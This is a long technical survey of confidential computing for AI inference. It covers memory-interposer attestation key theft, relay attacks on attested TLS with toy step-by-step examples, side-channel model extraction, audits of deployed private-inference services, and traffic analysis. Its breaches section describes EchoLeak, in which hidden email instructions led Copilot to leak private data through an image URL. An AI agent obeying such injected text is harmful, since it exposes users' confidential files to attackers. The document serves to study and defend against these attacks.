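In *TEE.fail*, published on 28 October 2025, Chuang and colleagues built an interposer for DDR5 memory from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They recorded the signals with an old logic analyser that wasn't designed for this work and could capture only one of the server's memory channels. Intel requires at least 16 channels for TDX, so the attacker also needs control of the host's operating-system kernel, which an operator already has, to put the target data on the recorded channel.

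The target was an Intel program that certifies the keys used to sign attestation reports. For each signature, the program generates a new secret number k, splits it into chunks, and uses each chunk to select an entry from a small table. With four-bit chunks, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit number takes 64 lookups. The program performs the same steps for every k, which defeats timing attacks. But it also writes each selected entry to memory, where an attacker can match its ciphertext to one of 16 dictionary entries and learn four bits of k.

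Someone who knows k can calculate the private key d from a single signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s × k = h + r × d (mod n),

where h is a fingerprint of the signed message and n is a public number. In a toy version with n = 17, suppose r = 3, s = 6 and h = 4, and the dictionary reveals that k = 6. Then 3 × d = 36 − 4 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 17, so d = 5. Real keys have 256 bits, but the calculation is just as easy.

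The researchers extracted this key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date. With it, they could sign a false report for any computer, including one without TDX. A customer who checked the report would find a valid signature that traced back to Intel.

The researchers used the stolen key against dstack, software from Phala Network that runs applications inside TDX. Dstack can also check a confidential GPU, so they presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A hosted notebook tool and a front end for language models both passed the checks while running without TEE protection. The fake CPU report was enough because the customer relied on the CPU's software to check the GPU. The researchers didn't break the GPU's key or read its memory.

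For the clinic, this would be worse than a side channel. The clinic's software would check both reports, find nothing wrong and release the key to the patient records. The operator could then read everything in ordinary memory instead of having to reconstruct it. Replacing Intel's attestation key wouldn't solve the whole problem. In a separate test on Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX, the team extracted an application's private key directly and used it to obtain the network's master key.

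The result on AMD was narrower. AMD's Zen 5 processors stop the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, which blocks earlier software attacks that compared ciphertexts. An interposer can still capture the ciphertext, and the researchers used one to extract a customer's signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. An attacker could use such a key to impersonate the customer's server, but not to forge an AMD report, which requires AMD's attestation key.

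*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the root secret behind the attestation key of EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD processors. An attacker may therefore be able to forge attestation reports for these processors without opening the server.

### The argument over physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't treat any of these interposer attacks as flaws in their products. Intel cites a 2021 paper in which it said its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection from tampering or replay, when an attacker has physical access. It declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

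Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, while the vendors rely on the operator to guard the building. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that secure enclaves are supposed to address.

The vendors published the exclusion years before the attacks, so a careful customer could have known about it. But encrypting memory makes little sense unless someone might read the memory from outside the processor, and a customer who hears that the operator can't see the data will reasonably assume that its technicians can't either. NVIDIA's exclusion of "sophisticated" physical attacks also seems harder to justify now that a hobbyist can build the equipment.

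*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as calling the removal of the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model. Glaze says the technology is for making compelled disclosure of customers' data too expensive. This seems a fair description of what today's hardware can do in a well-run data centre, but many customers think they are buying more than that.

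### Changes since the attacks

Intel can't fix the encryption with an update, because the fault is in the processor's hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes isn't realistic as of 2026. Newer Xeon processors have an optional mode that checks the integrity of memory. Intel recommends it as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM, but it shouldn't stop TEE.fail, which only reads memory traffic and doesn't alter it.

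Software can make a ciphertext dictionary less useful by storing a changing counter beside each piece of secret data, so that the ciphertext never repeats. A news report quoted in the comments under Schneier's post calls this a short-term fix. The method suits a few keys in an encryption library better than an agent's whole memory.

Most of the new work tries to establish where a server is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine runs in a data centre, and some blockchain projects now accept only processors on an approved list. Intel has published a standard way for an operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The processor's attestation report contains an identifier, so a customer can match the report to the operator's statement. If someone steals the processor's key, a factory reset creates a new identifier and invalidates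 the old statement.

The Ritual employee's post compares what the large clouds offered when it appeared:

- Google Cloud's TDX reports showed a genuine Intel processor and Google's firmware, but nothing that tied the machine to Google's buildings. Google publishes the firmware, so anyone could run it on a server in a basement and get a report that looked the same.
- Microsoft Azure signed a statement that the machine was in Azure, but the hardware report measured Microsoft's own software layer rather than the customer's operating system.
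- AWS signed the whole report for its Nitro system, which doesn't use this kind of memory encryption.

Intel hadn't yet shipped its tools for operators' statements. The author, who discloses working for a company that depends on TEEs, criticises all three providers in the post.

A proof of location would stop an outsider with a stolen key from posing as a cloud server. It wouldn't stop the cloud provider's own staff, because the provider signs the proof. The customer would therefore still depend on the provider to prevent physical tampering with the hardware that keeps out the provider's software.

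### Electromagnetic and power measurement

A chip's power draw and electromagnetic emissions vary as it computes. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs tend to emit stronger signals than CPUs because they use more power, and that an attacker doesn't always need to know how the chip works inside.

Attackers commonly test guesses about a secret against the measured signal. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by the known inputs 1, 3 and 5, and its signal is stronger when the binary result contains more 1s. A weight of 3 would give 3, 9 and 15, which contain two, two and four 1s. A weight of 5 would give 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three 1s. If the attacker measures a weak, a strong and then a medium signal, the weight is probably 5. Real measurements are much noisier, so the attacker has to average many of them.

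BarraCUDA, an attack by Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, used this approach to recover a neural network's weights from NVIDIA's Jetson modules, which are small computers for devices such as robots and cameras. TPUXtract, by Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, targeted Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for similar devices. It recovered a network's structure, such as the type and size of each layer, with 99.91% accuracy, but not its weights. Both attacks used a probe next to the chip, so neither shows that the attack works from across a room.

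Neither attack recovered a user's prompt, and both targeted image-recognition networks on chips far smaller than an H100. A data-centre GPU has many more units working at once under a large heat sink, which should make the signal harder to isolate. These results matter mainly to a company that places a secret model on hardware it doesn't control. The clinic would lose little from such an attack if it ran a public model, because anyone can already download the weights.

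### Who could carry out each attack

| Attack | Guarded data centre | Small hosting firm | Server the attacker owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page and cache tracing | A privileged insider, or an intruder who controls the host | Probably any administrator | Easy |
| Memory interposer | An insider with both physical and kernel access, or several people working together | Possibly one employee | Easy for a skilled hobbyist |
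| Electromagnetic probe | Very hard to do unnoticed | Possible, but unproven on large GPUs | Possible for a specialist |

The interposer is probably not the main worry in a large provider's data centre. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, fit it to the right server and collect the data without anyone reporting it. Estimates of how long the attack takes once the equipment is in place range from three minutes (Schneier) to about 15 minutes (the Ritual employee's post). But the attacker has to remove the memory module from its slot, so the victim's server would presumably have to go down first.

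Page and cache tracing is easier to hide there because it needs no equipment and no visit to the building. In principle, a single administrator could do it, or an intruder who had taken over the host. A government could also order the provider to cooperate and forbid it from telling the customer. The provider's rules on who may change the hypervisor, and whether it logs those changes, therefore matter more to the clinic than the physical security of the server room.

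At a small hosting firm, the same few people may manage both the software and the machines. Any of them could have the kernel access and physical access that TEE.fail needs, and might have hours alone with a server. Even if the firm is honest, an attestation report contains no information about how the firm controls its staff. A customer who can't inspect those controls is better protected against software intruders than against the firm.

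An attacker who owns the server doesn't have to get past physical security and can take as long as necessary. They can also steal a key from their own server and use it to sign false reports for other computers. Marketplaces that rent out strangers' GPUs are especially exposed, since anyone may join with hardware that passes the check. If the clinic's agent sends records to any server with a valid report, the attacker only needs to get the agent to connect to theirs. An agent should therefore check who operates the server as well as whether the hardware report is valid.

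## Formal analysis of remote attestation

An attestation report protects a clinic's patient records only if the clinic sends them to the machine that produced the report. An attacker on the network can pass messages between machines in so many ways that testing can miss a harmful combination. In formal analysis, researchers describe a protocol, an attacker and a security property in a precise language. A program then tries to prove that the property holds or to find a sequence of messages that breaks it.

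Before sending secrets, the clinic's software has to check that the processor is genuine, that it is running the expected code, that the report is fresh, and that the encrypted connection ends in that machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which uses a similar list, matches each goal to an attack. Forging defeats authenticity, tampering defeats integrity, replaying an old report defeats freshness, and relaying defeats the link between the report and the machine. The manufacturer's signature, the software fingerprint and the clinic's random number counter all of these attacks except relaying.

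### How a connection gets its keys

The clinic connects to the server over TLS, which starts with an exchange of messages called the handshake. The two sides use Diffie-Hellman to agree on a secret. In a toy version, each side picks a private number, raises 3 to that power and sends the remainder after dividing by 17. The clinic picks 4 and sends 13, and the server picks 6 and sends 15. The clinic then divides 15⁴ by 17, the server divides 13⁶ by 17, and both get a remainder of 16, which is the shared secret. In practice the numbers are so large that an eavesdropper who sees both messages can't work out the secret.

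This gives the clinic a private connection, but the clinic still doesn't know who is at the other end. The server therefore sends a certificate containing a public key and signs the handshake with the matching private key. In ordinary TLS, an outside authority vouches that the key belongs to the server named in the certificate.

Attested TLS adds the hardware's report to this process. According to Sardar, Moustafa and Aura's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026), some designs, including Intel's RA-TLS, send the report instead of an ordinary certificate. The server's software can fill in a field of the report, typically with a fingerprint of its public key and the clinic's random number. This links the report to a key, but not to a particular connection.

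### A relay attack, message by message

Suppose an attacker has stolen the honest server's private TLS key and can intercept the clinic's traffic. The attacker runs a second, unprotected machine, the diverted server.

1. The clinic sends a random number and its Diffie-Hellman value, 13. The diverted server intercepts the message.
2. The diverted server opens its own connection to the honest server. It passes on the clinic's random number but sends its own Diffie-Hellman value, 10, which comes from the private number 3.
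3. The honest server replies with 15, so the secret on this connection is 9. It also sends a genuine report covering its public key and the clinic's random number.
4. The diverted server sends this report to the clinic along with its own value, 10. It signs the handshake with the stolen key.
5. The clinic checks the manufacturer's signature, the software fingerprint, the random number and the public key. They are all correct, so it accepts the connection.
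6. The clinic encrypts the key to its patient records using the secret 4, which it shares with the diverted server.

The attacker never has to alter the attestation report. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) also describes an easier version of the attack, which works when the report covers only the client's random number. The attacker can then use its own key instead of stealing one.

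In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the clinic to another machine whose own report passes the check. If the report has replaced the ordinary certificate, the clinic knows what code is running but not whose server is running it. This is most dangerous when the attacker owns the other machine and has already broken its protection.

### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led the analysis of both attacks. The relay study used ProVerif, a program for analysing security protocols. ProVerif's standard attacker can read, change and inject any message on the network but can't break the cryptography, as *Misbinding Raw Public Keys to Identities in TLS* (2024) explains. Sardar's team also let the attacker learn the server's private TLS key after the server had generated it. They modelled TLS 1.3 with Diffie-Hellman and server-only authentication,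 starting from a version of the protocol they had already fixed to prevent diversion attacks.

The property they tested is fairly simple:

Client(ev, x) and Server(ev, y) ⇒ x = y

The property requires that if a client accepts a report ev on a connection with secret x, and a server issued that report on a connection with secret y, then x and y are the same. The toy attack violates this property because x is 4 and y is 9.

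The team tested this for three secrets, each corresponding to a different level of strength. The weakest level uses the Diffie-Hellman secret, the middle level uses the key that encrypts the client's part of the handshake, and the strongest uses the key that later encrypts the client's data. Any design that achieves one level also achieves every weaker one.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list seven possible contents for the report's free field:

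| What the report covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| Separate random number for attestation | No product listed |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's opening message | No product listed |
| Server's public key | No product listed |
| Attestation number and early exporter | No product listed |
| Attestation number and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, and Meta's updated specification |
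| Attestation number, public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft |

None of the seven prevents relay attacks. The team says this is because none includes a secret shared by the client and the server. They propose adding one through the server's handshake signature, which would achieve the middle level. A report sent during the handshake may be unable to achieve the strongest level, because the data key depends on the handshake messages, which include the report itself.

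### How serious is a stolen key?

One objection is that an attacker who can steal a key from a TEE has already defeated it. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, who develop the Cocos AI platform for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines, make a version of this argument in *TLS and TEEs*. They accept the finding but note that the attacker has to break memory isolation first. Cocos AI also creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker would have to extract it while the clinic was still waiting for the handshake to finish.

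That makes the attack much harder, but keys can leak in other ways. An operator might install the key from outside the TEE, or a software bug might expose it. The key might also be guessable if the random numbers used to generate it are weak. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could cause them to return poorly random numbers while signalling success. A service that keeps one key for weeks gives an attacker far more time than Cocos AI does. Attestation adds almost nothing over ordinary TLS if the server's key is stolen, because both then fail.

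The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors. It lists physical access, side channels and transient execution attacks (which exploit work that a processor starts then discards) as ways to extract the key. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with lower scores for other attacks on confidential computing and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links.

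The scores are weak support for that. TEE.fail has no score because the vendors exclude physical attacks, not because it does little harm. An attack like TEE.fail could also supply the stolen key that the relay needs. The better argument for fixing attested TLS is that it can be fixed in software, whereas the memory encryption in existing processors can't be changed.

### Who was affected, and what they did

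| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the attack publicly in February 2026. Had no patch when the CVE appeared in March, but redesigned the protocol in version 0.9.0. |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory on relay attacks on 29 July 2026, with a score of 7.4. Sardar and colleagues still listed it as vulnerable in September. |
| Meta's Private Processing | Updated its specification to cover the server's public key and a separate random number. Sardar and colleagues still listed it as vulnerable in September, and their disclosure timeline contains no acknowledgement from Meta. |
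| Privasys | Published advisories on 3 September 2026. The next day it retired the affected code in two of its libraries and moved to attestation after the handshake. |
| Confidential Computing Consortium project | Archived the code on 22 July 2026. |

The security company Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI without finding the relay attack. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, the audit didn't use formal methods. Meta's newer specification is still an improvement, because an attacker now needs the server's private key.

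In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic describe Cocos AI's fix, in which the attestation report also covers a value derived from the connection's secrets. They say an attacker with the private key can no longer relay the report. The reasoning looks sound, though their announcement doesn't include a formal proof of the new design.

Sardar's team has withheld its exploit code and says it took no real data from any system. The evidence that the designs are flawed is strong, partly because other IETF participants reproduced the attacks with their own models and a working demonstration. None of this evidence shows that anyone has used a relay attack against a real customer.

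### Current proposals at the IETF

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is developing a standard way to combine attestation with TLS. The main disagreement is about when the server should send its attestation report.

A draft by Sheffer and others (2026), revised in July, has the report sent during the handshake and allows later reports on the same connection. Sardar and colleagues argue that the early report can still be relayed because it doesn't cover a shared secret. The later reports may prevent this, but then the early one seems unnecessary.

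The alternative appears in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026). The clinic completes an ordinary handshake, including the usual certificate check, and then sends a fresh random number n. The server calculates

E = Exporter("Attestation", n) and B = Hash(public key, E).

The exporter is a standard TLS function that derives a new value from the connection's secrets. The server puts B in its report, and the clinic calculates its own B and compares the two. In the toy attack, the honest server would derive E from the secret 9 and the clinic would derive it from the secret 4, so the two values of B wouldn't match, even if the attacker had the server's private key.

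The clinic has to wait for this extra exchange before it can safely send records. But it can request another report later without reconnecting, which suits an agent that works for hours. The draft also forbids resuming an old session, because a resumed connection could carry data before attestation finishes.

*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, March 2026) reports no known attacks on attestation after the handshake. Sardar has an interest in the result as an author of the competing proposal, although four of that proposal's six authors also worked on the early-attestation draft.

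The group was still some way from a decision in the spring. The minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March record a poll in which 7 people said they had read the latest early-attestation draft and 19 said they hadn't. The July versions of both drafts were still individual proposals. A separate July draft by Ritz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture*, proposes shared terminology and a general pattern for binding reports to connections.

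### Tying a machine to a data centre

The clinic can't determine where the machine is, even from a correctly bound report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attributes diversion attacks to the protocol's focus on software integrity rather than server location.

One remedy is to accept reports only from processors on a signed list for a known data centre. Proof of Cloud and Intel's operator statements broadly work this way. Miladinovic and colleagues note that Cocos AI's policy file can already require a particular chip on AMD machines.

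The clinic needs both a list like this and binding. The list would stop an attacker from diverting the clinic to a machine in a basement, but it wouldn't stop a relay attack, because the relayed report contains the honest server's identifier, which is on the list. Binding stops the relay attack by ensuring that the connection ends in the machine that produced the report, but that machine could still be in the basement.

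Clients also need a way to obtain the list of legitimate identifiers, a problem participants raised in the SEAT discussions, and someone has to update the list whenever a provider replaces a server. An independent auditor could maintain the list instead of the provider, but would need regular access to the provider's buildings.

### What a proof covers and what it misses

A formal proof covers every sequence of messages that the modelled attacker could send, whereas an experiment shows only that one attack works on one system. This coverage is how the analysis could rule out seven designs at once. When a property fails, tools such as ProVerif can also produce the steps of an attack, so developers can change the design and rerun the analysis before writing any code.

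A proof covers only the properties the researchers thought to test. Sardar's earlier analysis found diversion attacks but missed the relay attacks. Earlier formal studies of TLS had found attacks on many variants of the protocol, but *Misbinding Raw Public Keys to Identities in TLS* reports that none had explicitly examined servers that use raw public keys instead of certificates.

A formal analysis accounts for leaked keys only if its model includes them. Sardar and colleagues state that their protocol relies on the platform to generate the server's identity key inside the trusted environment and never let it out. The TLS software must also keep the connection's own keys secret. If it leaks them, an attacker can read everything the clinic and the honest server send each other, even though the two connected normally. An attacker who has used an interposer to extract a processor's attestation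 key can also sign a false report for their own connection, and the binding check will pass.

Code can also fail to follow a sound design. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its check for AMD processors could accept a report whose free field was empty or missing. Such a report isn't tied to any key or connection, so it makes no difference which of the seven designs is used. The flaw's severity score was 9.1, well above that of the original relay attack.

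## Measurements and incidents from deployed services

Apple, Google and Meta now process some of their users' AI requests in TEEs or similar protected hardware, and OpenAI has begun testing such a service. Auditors have found serious flaws in these systems, mostly in the software around the hardware. EchoLeak, a well-documented flaw in a deployed AI agent, was also in software.

### What outsiders can check

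Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. At first it ran only on Apple's own chips. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), researchers can inspect the software releases, check that the public log of releases is consistent, and run a release in a simulated environment on a Mac. Such a log makes it hard to give one customer a spying version of the software without leaving a trace. Apple also commissions an outside review of how it sets up the service. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), prepared with Ernst & Young, covers the provisioning system for the year to April 2026.

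In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, including agents that use tools. The servers there combine Intel TDX, Google's Titan security chip and, according to NVIDIA, Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the company doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop side-channel attacks by someone who controls the host. Apple counts the host's software as part of what users must trust, so it opens that software to inspection. Google Cloud says the two companies built an open-source host stack for this. If the stack works as described, it should make attacks such as TDXRay much harder, because the operator would need an altered hypervisor, which shouldn't pass the check.

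Apple keeps a ledger of every Google server in the fleet and requires attestation from two independent vendors for the most sensitive components. A stolen Intel key, like the one TEE.fail extracted, shouldn't be enough to fake a server. But Apple planned to phase these protections in over the summer, so the announcement includes some that were not yet fully in place.

Outsiders can inspect less of Google's own service, Private AI Compute. Google publishes a fingerprint of each program before it handles requests, but a fingerprint only lets someone detect a change. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a rival open design, criticises the service for being closed source and providing no program file to inspect. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes plans to let outsiders inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

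*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of the system that the security consultancy NCC Group carried out for Google over 100 person-days. The reviewers explain that the user's phone trusts a key, and that Google's internal systems let a server use the key only after checking the server's hardware report. They judged that this protects users well against a rogue administrator. But Google could still expose the data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization", which might include obeying a court order. The review also did not cover the AMD-based confidential platform that several parts of the service run on.

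Meta's Private Processing runs on AMD SEV-SNP and H100 GPUs. It handles WhatsApp features such as message summaries and, according to PPC Land, a private AI chat called Incognito Chat. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that the phone checks the server's software against a log kept by Cloudflare. Requests travel through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's IP address from Meta and makes it hard to steer one person's messages to a compromised server.

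Meta promises to give eligible researchers the program files but keeps the models and system prompts private. This is a significant gap for an agent because the system prompt largely determines what it does with a user's data. The document also says that the H100's HBM isn't encrypted, which supports the more cautious reading of NVIDIA's design.

| Service | What outsiders can check | What users still have to trust |
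|---|---|---|
| Apple, own data centres | Software releases, public log, some source code | Apple's chips and its physical security |
| Apple on Google Cloud | Apple has promised all program files and access to live servers | Protections that were still arriving in summer 2026 |
| Google Private AI Compute | Fingerprints of programs, audit summary | What the programs do, and Google as a whole |
| Meta Private Processing | Program files for eligible researchers, Cloudflare's log, reports in the app | Private prompts and models, and that Meta doesn't collude with its partners |

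A clinic can't run its own agent on these finished products. Microsoft's Azure comes closer to allowing this. *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (2024) describes a preview with the speech-recognition model Whisper, in which the customer encrypts a recording so that only an attested machine can get the key to read it. Azure also rents confidential virtual machines with an H100, where the clinic could install its own software and check the attestation reports itself.

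### What the auditors found at Meta

NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing Meta's service. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. In one, the hypervisor could have given the confidential virtual machine extra network connections, through which private data might leave. In another, an attacker could have kept using an old version of the software with known flaws, because the phone didn't check how recent the software's log entry was.

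Trail of Bits examined the system before launch too and found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four in detail:

- The system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its fingerprint of the software. A malicious employee could have used one of these settings to load spying code, and the attestation report would have looked the same.
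- The fingerprint didn't cover the tables that describe the machine's hardware. A malicious hypervisor could have used them to read private memory, much as in the BadAML attack.
- The phone believed what the AMD firmware reported about its own version. Old firmware with known flaws could simply have reported a newer version.
- Attestation reports didn't include anything fresh from the phone, so someone who broke into one server once could have reused its report indefinitely.

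Meta fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones unfixed. To fix the last problem in the list, it added the phone's random number to each report, but this still allowed the relay attack that formal analysis later found.

The main problems that the two teams highlight barely overlap, even though both teams were skilled and had access to the code, which suggests that neither list was complete. The clinic probably can't afford two audits of its own agent, and a single audit may miss important problems. An attacker could exploit any of the four flaws above without breaking AMD's encryption.

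### OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere

OpenAI began piloting Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and answers stay encrypted while attested, isolated hardware processes them. The pilot is the closest any of the largest AI companies has come to offering its best models in TEEs to outside businesses.

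Anthropic has published a research design in which a small trusted program decrypts data and passes it to the accelerator. It explored this approach because not all accelerators fully support confidential computing. *OpenPcc* notes that the company hasn't released an implementation.

Both companies also announced privacy products in 2026 that are easy to confuse with confidential computing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a way for businesses to keep activity logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while automated systems look for misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews something similar. These products control who can read stored conversations. Neither announcement describes a TEE, so customers can't assume the products protect a prompt while a GPU is processing it.

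In September 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated model server. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish all of the serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. If Cohere does so, business customers could check more of its service than they can at most of its rivals.

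### What confidential mode costs

Reported performance losses from confidential computing on an H100 are usually below 10%. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured a 4–8% drop in throughput, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found an overhead below 7% for most typical requests and almost none for their largest model, with 70 billion parameters. They work with Phala, which sells confidential AI services, but the two papers' results agree fairly well.

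Most of the slowdown comes from moving data. The GPU computes at about its normal speed, but everything that crosses PCIe goes through the encryption and staging buffer that Gu and colleagues describe. Intel acknowledges that staging buffers reduce performance and presents them as a stopgap until TDX Connect is available.

If this adds 1 millisecond to every decode step, the effect depends on the model's size. A small model that takes 5 milliseconds per step would take 6 and lose 17% of its throughput, while a larger model that takes 20 milliseconds would lose 5%. If the larger model answers many requests in one batch and each step takes 25 milliseconds, the loss would fall to 4%, because all the requests share the extra millisecond.

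Encryption can slow an agent more than these averages suggest. While the clinic's agent waits for the booking system, the service may move its KV cache to the CPU's memory to free space for another user. A 50,000-token session takes up about 16 GB. The move takes about a third of a second at an ordinary PCIe speed of 50 GB per second, but more than three seconds if the CPU can encrypt only 5 GB per second. The service then has to move the cache back afterwards. The session's text is only about 200 KB and would cross almost instantly. Benchmarks that send one prompt and wait for one answer don't measure this delay.

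Splitting a model across several Hopper GPUs adds no encryption overhead, because the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. Meta accepts this risk for some uses, partly because nobody sells equipment for tapping the link, and is looking at Blackwell as a replacement. NVIDIA advertises nearly identical speed with and without confidential mode on Blackwell. That's plausible for large models on one or several GPUs, but a customer should measure its own agent's speed before relying on the claim.

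For a provider, the loss means buying more hardware. If a fleet of 100 GPUs loses 6% of its throughput, it does the work of 94. Serving the original load takes

100 / 0.94 ≈ 106.4 GPUs,

so about 106, or 107 with no shortfall at all. At 4% the answer is about 104, and at 8% about 109.

Other privacy choices can add more overhead than the encryption. Meta discards the KV cache after every request, which leaves no old cache for an attacker to steal, but the phone has to send the whole conversation again each time. If an agent worked this way for 20 rounds and each round added 2,000 tokens, the model would process 2,000 tokens of input in the first round, 4,000 in the second and so on, for a total of 420,000. With a cache kept between rounds, it would process 40,000. Discarding the cache would probably raise the bill by more than 6%, though not tenfold, because prefill is fairly quick.

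### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Services usually send an answer a few tokens at a time so that the user can start reading before it is complete. TLS encrypts the text but doesn't hide its length, so a packet containing "appointment" is eight bytes longer than one containing "the". The gaps between packets also show how long the model took to generate each piece.

Whisper Leak, an attack that Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, uses these sizes and gaps to identify the subject of a conversation. The researchers trained classifiers to tell questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated questions, and tested them on 28 language models. Many classifiers scored above 98% on a standard measure that combines precision and recall.

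An attacker monitoring a whole network faces a harder problem, because very few conversations are about the chosen subject. The researchers therefore also estimated results for one target conversation among 10,000 others. For many models, the classifier found 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. In a million conversations with 100 targets, that would mean identifying 5 to 20 of the targets, all correctly. The attacker has to choose the subject in advance and can't read the answer, but revealing the subject alone may endanger a political dissident.

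OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding meaningless text of random length to each piece of the answer, and Mistral added a similar feature. Providers can also send several tokens together or insert fake packets. The researchers found that each of these defenses reduced the attack's accuracy but none stopped it completely.

Confidential computing doesn't prevent traffic analysis, because the packets look the same whether or not they come from a TEE. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that message length leaked information in Meta's service, and concluded that any practical system carries some risk of traffic analysis. Meta also tries to hide the size of messages between its own servers, because the sizes could reveal how one of its models classified a user's text.

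Relays don't entirely solve the problem either. In Google's service, Anderson and colleagues found that someone might be able to link a request to a user by comparing the timing of traffic entering and leaving the relay. They rated this as hard to exploit, and Google replied that requests from its many other users obscure the timing. A small clinic with its own server wouldn't have enough other traffic to do the same.

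An agent's outside connections can reveal even more. When Meta's chatbot searches the web, the query leaves the TEE as plain text. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and doesn't attach the user's identity, but a query that short can still include a diagnosis and the name of a town.

### Breaches on record

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, could let an attacker steal private data by sending an employee an email. The email looked ordinary but contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files, then follow the instructions and put private data into the web address of an image. The employee's software would send the data to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking anything.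 Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

A TEE wouldn't have stopped this. The defences that work are in the agent's software, such as blocking images from unknown addresses and keeping outsiders' emails separate from confidential files.

A more troubling case for confidential computing came in November 2026, when the security researcher HD Moore sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets and found that someone tried to use them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes prompts on to many providers, disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) adds that findings from the security company Dragos that month included requests that customers had marked for zero data retention. OpenRouter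 removed 125 endpoints from its list of services eligible for such requests.

This doesn't show that anyone broke a TEE. A prompt can leak before it enters one or after it leaves, and attested software can also keep a log. One provider out of three is too few to conclude much from, although Miller points out that TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. The case shows that a provider can use TEEs for everything and still come under suspicion. The clinic could also run the same simple test by planting a fake password, though this would only detect thieves who use what they steal.

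### No confirmed hardware attack so far

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a hardware side-channel attack on a production AI service. Whisper Leak worked on real services but used network traffic. TEE.fail fooled real software, but the researchers attacked their own machines.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. An attacker who only measures timing changes nothing and leaves no obvious trace, and the victim sees at most a slight slowdown. If the operator is the attacker, it also controls the host's logs. Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, which a defender might have used to notice unusual activity. A stolen prompt contains no evidence of how it was taken. If ten such attacks took place in a year and each had a 2% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

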